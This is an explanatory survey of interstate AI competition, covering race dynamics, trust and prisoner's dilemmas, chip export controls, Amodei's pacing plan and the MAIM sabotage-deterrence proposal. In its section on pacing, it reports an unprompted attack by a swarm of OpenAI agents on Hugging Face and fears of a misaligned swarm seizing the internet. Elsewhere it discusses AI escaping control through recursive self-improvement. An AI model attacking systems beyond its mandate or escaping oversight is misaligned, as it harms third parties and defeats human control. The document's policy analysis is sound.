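# Interstate competition over advanced AI and whether states will cede or coordinate control of their systems

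## What states compete over, and what giving up control means

Interstate competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among governments, above all those of the United States and China, to build more capable AI systems than their opponents and to gain military and economic strength from them. Each government can see its rival's data centres by satellite and estimate how much computing power they hold. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms run there and what the resulting systems can do. Each government has to decide how fast to build with this limited information. It also has to decide whether its own officials, the machines themselves, or a body shared with its rival will command the systems once they exist.

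Governments disagree about what they are competing for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expects some of them to treat AI as an ordinary technological race, in which a country should keep up for strategic and economic reasons, and others to treat it as a contest that only one side can win. In the second view, the prize is superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) define in *The Manhattan Trap* as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would, for example, design weapons, break codes and plan campaigns better than the best human specialist in each field. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar that means AI that at least matches the most competent people at most cognitive work. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.

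On this view, superintelligence is worth racing for because it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. A state would have such a lead if its AI could find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them before they fired. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap in capability could produce this lead, because rivals would match or interrupt a gradual advance. Even a sudden leap might not be enough. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and add that espionage might make any advantage short-lived.

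It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite both documents but deny that a race to AGI was under way when they wrote. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) nevertheless predicts that the competition will intensify, and uncertainty about the other side's aims may be enough to cause this.

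### Ceding control to machines, and ceding it to an agreement

A government cedes control downward when it lets its own machines make decisions that an official or commander used to make, as when an air-defence system fires without waiting for an order. The state keeps its freedom of action towards other states, but its officials decide less of what it does. A government cedes control outward when it accepts limits that it cannot lift alone, such as a treaty with inspections, a moratorium on certain systems, or a single project run jointly with the rival. Its officials still make the decisions, but within a narrower range, and foreigners have some say over whether they have stayed inside it.

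Competition makes handing control to AI attractive, because a state can do it alone and in secret, and hopes to gain speed at once. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders who compare forces run by people with forces run by AI will conclude that the AI is faster and perhaps cheaper. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how the mere suspicion that "the other side might be doing it" can lead governments to bring AI into decisions about war, based on threats that the sellers of such tools may have exaggerated. Several governments have given assurances that people will keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating it, and suspect that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

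Handing decisions to an agreement with a rival has none of these attractions. It requires the rival's consent and benefits the state only while the rival complies. Inspectors who check compliance may also learn military secrets. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state will give up its power to defect from a bargain if others lose theirs too, but will otherwise want to keep it. Fear of a rival therefore gives a state a reason to hand decisions to machines and a reason not to hand any to an agreement.

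States can also cede some control to one another to avoid losing it to their own AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes that each country insist that its adversary keep people in command of its weapons, since an enemy's officers, however little one trusts them, may be less dangerous than an enemy's fully autonomous arsenal.

### Why states that want safety may still race

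Jervis's security dilemma arises because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an AI version of the dilemma from a simulation exercise in Paris. The players representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI. The moderator told them that they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip plants are.

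Whether there is a way out of such a dilemma depends on what each side most wants, and analysts use two simple games to model the possibilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Two firms are in this position if both would profit from high prices but each gains by undercutting the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the pro-racing view, which they reject. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

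| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. The older name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it could lead to war, an uncontrollable system, or the end of democratic government even in the country that wins.

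| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is better if *q* is greater than one ninth, so A needs very little trust in B.

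That reassuring result depends on the payoffs chosen. If A regards being left behind as subjugation and scores it at −20 instead of 0, the confidence it needs in B's restraint rises to about 72 per cent. If A also scores a mutual race at −20, because it would be just as ruinous, then A loses nothing by restraint when B races, and any trust in B is enough. Much of the argument over racing is about these two payoffs, how bad it is to lose and how bad it is for both sides to race. Jervis thought that the first, the fear of being exploited, drives the security dilemma most strongly.

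The prisoner's dilemma is the more popular picture, but another LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues against it. A formal model can also shift from one picture to the other when its assumptions change. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

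### Promises that a stronger state could break

If two governments faced only a trust dilemma, they should be able to resolve it by talking. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to do so if coordination were their only problem. He identified two other obstacles. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one or both would later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace, and repeated dealings do not help because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate later.

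Superintelligence would make this commitment problem unusually severe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could disregard every treaty it had signed, since no one could punish it. Its rival might gladly accept a promise to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, if the state could make that promise binding.

A state that cannot rely on such a promise may consider a preventive attack, striking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, exploits the advantage of striking first.) Fearon's model shows why bargaining may not prevent this. Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values a payoff next year at nine tenths of the same payoff this year, so holding the prize forever is worth 10 today. War would reduce the declining state's payoff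 by 1. That state has an even chance of winning today, but from next year its chance will be one in ten.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth a tenth of 10, minus 1, which is nothing, so the rival could demand everything and get it. Waiting is therefore worth less than fighting. Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to a war, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep to it.

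The likely targets of an attack in an AI race would be data centres and chip plants. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to keep a cyber or conventional strike limited. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, which policymakers may dismiss as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

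### From advice to autonomous weapons

Armed forces can give machines varying degrees of control over decisions. A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments and leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, it might rank the vehicles in a drone's video by how likely they are to be missile launchers, and an officer would choose among them. With a human in the loop, the machine can also prepare the strike, but a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) describes humans on the loop as mostly observing and occasionally intervening.

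An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though someone may still supervise it and be able to call it off. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains in an account of United Nations talks on such weapons that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. States at those talks have argued for more than a decade over binding rules. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, not on how it looks or what software it runs. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes all the decisions about targets and force, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

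These distinctions are a weaker guide than they seem to who is making the decision. If a system proposes 180 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them, the officer has 20 seconds per target. That is enough time to read a screen but hardly enough to check whether the information is correct, and an officer who hesitates may fear letting the enemy shoot first. The record shows a human approval, but in practice the machine has made the decision. More time would not solve every problem. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that oversight becomes fragile when an outside supplier controls the options, refusals and defaults that a system presents, because the person in the loop can choose only from what is presented. The argument concerns design and does not rest on measurements of how officers behave, but it identifies a loss of control that a count of human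 approvals would miss. Delegation therefore includes cases in which a person still gives the final approval.

### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Arms control developed around objects that inspectors could find and count, and AI differs from them in several ways. It is general-purpose, so a model that helps a company write software may also help an army plan an attack. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is impossible, which is too sweeping. Katzke and Futerman share its pessimism about AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian work because it would need the very largest data centres. AI is also easy to copy. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can catch up with an owner who spent a fortune developing it, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance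 Research* (2025) finds no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of released weights. Private firms build most of the leading systems and supply governments with models and computing power, so a treaty between states would have to bind companies that neither government fully directs. Capability is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two rivals may each believe they are ahead. Specialised chips are the most promising thing to count, although they are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Even a perfect count of chips would miss a good deal. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that cheap drones, assembled from commercial parts and guided by fairly simple models, can destroy far more expensive equipment while falling outside any rule based on a model's size or the computing power used to build it.

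## The case for staying ahead of the rival

Because limits on AI are hard to define and harder to check, many American officials and executives would rather rely on their country's strength. They want the United States to build the most capable systems first and to stop China from catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the purest form of this view AGI Racing. A state that races makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI first. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors'.

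### The argument for leading

Proponents of staying ahead start from the claim that AGI is feasible soon. If it is, and more than one country has the talent and computers to build it, one country's refusal will not prevent it. They also claim that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it had AGI and its rivals did not. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning, large numbers of AGI systems could do most or all human labour, including scientific research. The economy and technology of the state that owned them would advance far beyond everyone else's, giving that state military superiority. Many proponents expect this to happen quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build a successor that is even better at it. In such an "intelligence explosion", a lead of a few months could become enormous.

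Proponents usually fear that an authoritarian rival would use that power to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI. Proponents argue that if China is already trying to reach AGI, or soon will be, the only safe course is to get there first.

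Each claim depends on the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AGI did not bring dominance, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the losers could resist together and might later catch up. A country might still want to lead, as it might in aircraft or medicine, but it would have little reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to do so.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an early and influential argument for staying ahead. He warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style programme.

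The Trump administration has continued to describe AI development as a race since its 2025 action plan. In September 2026 the president declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counted. It is unclear from these remarks whether the prize is superintelligence or a commercial and military edge. Coming second would be as dangerous as Aschenbrenner fears only if the prize is superintelligence.

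Proponents also argue that slowing AI development for safety's sake would slow research on the central safety problem, alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend. Researchers may need very capable models to study how such models go wrong, and may need those models' help to fix the faults. Proponents add that a slowdown would postpone the cures and economic growth that AI could bring.

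### A lead to spend on caution

Some people want the United States to stay ahead so that it has time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner hoped that it could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in a 2025 interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making sure that its systems were safe. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead for the same reason, and also because a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

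In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this idea into a programme. Amodei wrote that calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

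His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
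3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Pacing in this sense does not require companies to stop training models, but competition with China limits how far they can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any more. Amodei thinks those projects would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If the projects escaped those risks, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

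In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he sees a contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control while imagining that China's AI would obey the state. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei also says that Chinese projects might fail at alignment. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how an advantage in models would become military domination. Amodei gives drones as an example of what he fears, but someone would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train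 the units.

A more practical difficulty is that the government in the lead may not want to give up any of its advantage. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the United States must not lose its lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Amodei's strategy needs a government that will work hard to gain months on China and then give up some of them, but a government that thinks every month counts is unlikely to give them up.

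### How far ahead the United States is

A larger lead lets the United States be more cautious. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure, with the best Chinese models scoring about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

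These figures measure how well publicly released models do on tests. They probably understate the lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this, based on its author's judgement. But the overall gap of seven months may overstate the lead where it is most dangerous for the gap to be small. China appears to be closest in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself, and that skill matters most for automating AI research and for finding ways to break into computers.

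Test scores do not measure national power. Bauschard notes that the United States could have the AI model that is best at mathematics while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would look for a specific advantage, such as a Chinese system that could break into American weapons without American systems being able to detect or stop it. A general lead of seven months might or might not include such an advantage.

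Another way to estimate the lead is to compare computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculates that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, which is close to what the tests show. But IFP had little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and relied partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

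Amodei hopes for more time than these numbers allow. He wants an extra year or two, but says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which is probably seven to nine months. In 2025 he had imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months, which would now be most of the lead.

The calculation is less discouraging if slowing America also slows China. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. They learn from American models, buy training material more cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that American labs have proved. Without such help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs would get their new material six months later, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen.

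Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead more, though perhaps less than one would expect, because each further gain in capability requires a multiple of the compute used before. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose one doubling and keep a lead of nearly ten months, before accounting for distillation. This is a rough illustration that assumes the past relation between compute and capability will continue, and it leaves out what might happen if AI began to do most AI research. The ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first getting China's agreement.

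Chinese labs also cannot overtake the United States just by following it. They would have to make advances of their own, with far fewer chips. This weakens the claim that any US slowdown would give China the lead, but China could still catch up.

### Keeping chips from China

The main way to preserve the lead is to control exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls suit this purpose because few companies can make either. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. China's own industry is far from replacing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an estimate that the total computing power of the chips made by Huawei, China's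 leading supplier, will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The export controls have several gaps. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres in other countries, which a ban on shipments to China does not cover. ChinaTalk suggested that these companies might soon lose that access. In June 2026 American officials had to issue an emergency patch to close a loophole for overseas subsidiaries, and ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* described another loophole, involving chip foundries, as still wide open. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has also repeatedly loosened the controls itself, and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

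Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation, which requires only access to an American model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. A ChinaTalk article questions whether this will solve the problem. Resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies, and when a model writes code, the code and the steps it takes remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

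The US government has also begun to restrict the models themselves. That same June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter limiting foreign access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline for everyone. The letter apparently followed concerns that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Officials had used export law to keep American companies ahead, but in this case it temporarily took the leading American product off the market.

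The United States can both slow down and widen its lead, since tighter chip controls lengthen the lead that a slowdown would use up. A columnist in The New Indian Express sees a tension between the two aims. The conflict is over what China would do. The columnist cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the columnist, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply is cut. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more for safety than another chip rule, but that conclusion comes from a model and no one has tested it on governments.

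China has not accepted the reasoning behind the controls. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Anthropic does compete with Chinese labs and would gain if they fell behind, which is a reason to check its claims but does not make them false. China also argues that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place.

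### Whether China is racing

The case for staying ahead is most urgent if China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to catch up with American ones. They have collected American models' outputs on a huge scale, they employ many of the world's best researchers, and 80,000 Hours expects them to match Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months of its release. But companies in an ordinary commercial rivalry would behave in much the same way, so this is only weak evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

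The finances and practices of China's AI companies fit a race for dominance less well. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of them publish their best models for anyone to download. A government that expected the next model to bring world domination would probably not let its companies release it. But openness also helps a country that is behind, because it wins users and weakens the leader's business, and China might close its models if it drew ahead.

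Some Chinese researchers do feel they are in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that if he stopped working, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates his post, in which he says that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. Like Aschenbrenner, but from the Chinese side, Liu argues that someone will build the technology and the rival cannot be trusted with it, so he must keep going. He was speaking for himself and mostly about companies, so his post is not evidence of government policy. But many Chinese readers agreed with him, which suggests that American talk of keeping China behind is making some people there more willing to race.

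Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China talks or behaves in public as though it were trying to beat the United States to that goal. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and would benefit from lighter regulation.

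Evidence that Americans spread a story does not show that the story is false, and a secret Chinese programme would leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The public record indicates that China wants to be a leading AI power, but no one has shown that it is pursuing superintelligence in order to dominate other states.

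Supporters of staying ahead can reply that a lead is worth keeping even if China is relaxed about the competition now. Xi Jinping could change his mind in a week, perhaps in response to an American success or accident, but chip plants and data centres take years to build. If the United States gave up its lead because China seemed relaxed, it might not be able to regain it once China's intentions changed.

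The reply is strong for chips but weaker for models, since Chinese labs have shown that a country can make up months by following closely, and American labs, with more computing power, could do the same as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their work. It therefore supports keeping the lead in chips and protecting models from theft more than it supports building each new model as fast as possible. Beijing can reason the same way, since it cannot be sure what Washington will want in five years and can see that the United States has 16 times its computing power. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, talk of a race could push it into one.

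## The case for deterring a rival's project with the threat of sabotage

A state that has fallen behind has no lead to protect it, and a state that is ahead may want protection in case its rival catches up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each side threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and hope it would deter states from trying to dominate others through AI, because any state that tried would have to expect the others to disable its project before it succeeded.

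### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would try to stop a rival's project if it saw the rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could use the system to subjugate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system, which may then threaten every country, including the one that built it. Either outcome would put the government's survival at risk, and the government could not rely on the rival's promise to use the system peacefully.

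They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state running a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even that state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

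The threat is credible, on this view, because advanced AI projects are hard to protect. They depend on enormous above-ground data centres, which no country can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could make it take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. Many AI companies also have weak security, so foreign intelligence agencies can find out what they are doing.

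A worried government could respond in steps. It would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage that slowed the project, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. If those failed, it might physically attack these facilities. The last step would be attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also deny that they are calling for attacks, just as Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war.

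*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents write more cautiously that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic. The cautious version is easier to defend, because although the United States and China probably can damage each other's AI projects, deterrence also requires each to threaten this and to believe the other's threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A defender of the paper, replying beneath their article, conceded that the paper could have separated description from advice more clearly. The commenter's view is that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states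 should work to keep them that way.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable by telling each other which projects they would attack and how, so that a limited cyberattack would not look like the start of a war. They also want governments to improve their cyber weapons so that missiles are not needed, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would use inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which may not respond to threats.

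The most surprising recommendation is that states should agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Each feared that a side with good enough defences would be tempted to attack.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name MAIM on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

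| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, and perhaps other targets |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What would trigger it | Missiles that radar and satellites can detect | Research progress that outsiders have to infer |
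| What acting would achieve | Punishment, after the harm is done | An end to the danger, or only a delay |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that cannot survive one |

The difference in timing matters most. A leader who is unsure whether nuclear missiles are coming can wait, as long as enough of the country's weapons would survive to strike back. But waiting to confirm that a rival is about to reach superintelligence may mean losing the chance to stop it, which gives leaders a reason to act on weak evidence. Mazarr therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

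Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption, and say they offered the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the idea. They use this difference from nuclear deterrence to answer some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections. Unlike nuclear deterrence, they argue, MAIM doesn't require a victim to know who attacked or to have weapons left to retaliate with, because a state may abandon a project that it expects someone to sabotage, even if it could never prove who did it. They add that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for generations.

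Hendrycks and colleagues compare sabotaging a rival's AI project to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states do sabotage projects they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China got the bomb. A powerful state may see a dangerous rival rising and be able to interfere, yet still decide to live with the result.

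### Seeing the danger and knowing where the line is

To deter a rival's project, a government has to know roughly how far along the project is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government would know this about the other. Satellites cannot see a new algorithm, which may matter as much as chips and data centres. DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released R1, having spent far less than American companies on comparable models. Breakthroughs may also come too fast for spies to report, or they may come from any of a dozen or more labs.

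Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or they might miss a real breakthrough and never get another chance to respond. Closer monitoring brings its own problems, because spying to track a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work, and a state that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information about how advanced it is.

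Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes these dangers with or without MAIM. They argue that governments unable to see what their rivals are doing might panic and attack even without a deterrence regime, and that the inspections and communication MAIM recommends would make this less likely. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But a policy of sabotage makes misreading a rival more dangerous, because a government that might have responded by speeding up its own research could attack instead. It also gives governments a stronger reason to hide their AI projects, so MAIM improves visibility only if inspections reveal more than governments hide for fear of sabotage.

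A government might also see what its rival is doing and not be alarmed by it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American projects. But it notes that doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. This routine activity is good evidence that China will have the means of sabotage, but weaker evidence that its leaders would risk a war by using them.

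Even with good intelligence, a government would need to decide what it would not tolerate. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out three requirements for a red line. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the other side must be able to detect the crossing, and both must know where the line is. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as one red line, but companies will probably automate research gradually. If AI did half of a lab's research this year, 70 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after, no single increase would look like grounds for an attack. Strategists call advancing in such small steps salami slicing.

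MIRI adds that drawing the line at AI research done by AI may leave rivals too little time to act. A model that is good at ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, so a company could move from a harmless use to a forbidden one very quickly. Some people think recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could identify it and respond.

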